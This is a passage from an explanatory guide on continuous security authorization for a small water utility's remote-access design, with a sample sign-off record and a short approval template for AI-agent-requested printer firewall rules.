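Continuous authorization is meant to solve this. The official approves a system together with the way its team will monitor and change it. The authorization stays in force as long as the monitoring shows that the controls work and the changes stay within agreed limits. As with the IT manager's printer rule, a person approves the process for making changes instead of each change.

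Deployment without individual sign-off works only if the system is monitored effectively. According to Carroll, continuous monitoring became a formal federal requirement in 2014, but agencies rarely achieve it, so officials instead grant authorizations that last one to three years and review the system again when they expire. Nearly all claims of very fast or continuous authorization come from projects that had already built the necessary automation and relationships with officials.

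A small utility has neither, so it should keep an expiry date and add a few cheap alarms. For example, software can compare the firewall's actual rules with the approved table every night and alert the engineer to any difference. This would reveal a rule that an AI agent had added the day before, but it wouldn't detect a new threat or a forgotten modem.

### A sign-off record with conditions and an expiry date

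Suppose the assessor's attempt to log in from the technician's desk fails, as it should, and the assessor accepts version 4 of the utility's design. The engineer's signature statement describes the checks behind the approval, but the utility also needs a short record that staff can consult when something changes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Remote maintenance access, version 4, with the file's hash |
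| Reason for individual sign-off | A failure could endanger the water supply; outside vendors connect; the design is new to the utility |
| Decision | Approved for the pump vendor only |
| Signer | The control systems engineer, with name and date |
| Residual risk | The general manager's signed acceptance, in a separate document |
| Conditions before use | The integrator shows that the firewall matches the approved table; office logins to both control-room machines fail; the night operators rehearse the emergency procedure |
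| Changes that need no new signature | Removing a vendor's account; replacing a failed device with the same model and settings; installing a security update to the gateway, if the login and firewall tests pass afterwards |
| Changes that end the approval | A new path to the controllers; another vendor; any edited or regenerated version of the design |
| Assumptions to recheck | The equipment inventory and the list of machines that accept remote logins, every three months, by the maintenance team |
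| New threats | The engineer reads the gateway vendor's security notices every week and tells the general manager if the risk has grown |
| If the approval lapses | The engineer disables vendor access the same day; operators use the emergency procedure until the engineer and the general manager decide what to do |
| Expiry | 12 months after signature |

The entry on lapsed approval matters because the pumps have to keep running. Without it, anyone who finds an unexplained firewall rule at night has to choose between leaving a possible attacker connected and cutting off the vendor who might be needed for a repair.

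For the printers, the IT manager can sign a much shorter record:

> Software may add a rule that lets named office computers send print jobs to one office printer. The printer may not open connections to other machines. Software must reject any other rule and send it to me. The log must show which AI agent requested each rule and for whom. I am responsible for every rule that this template allows. This approval ends after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the template or the checks.
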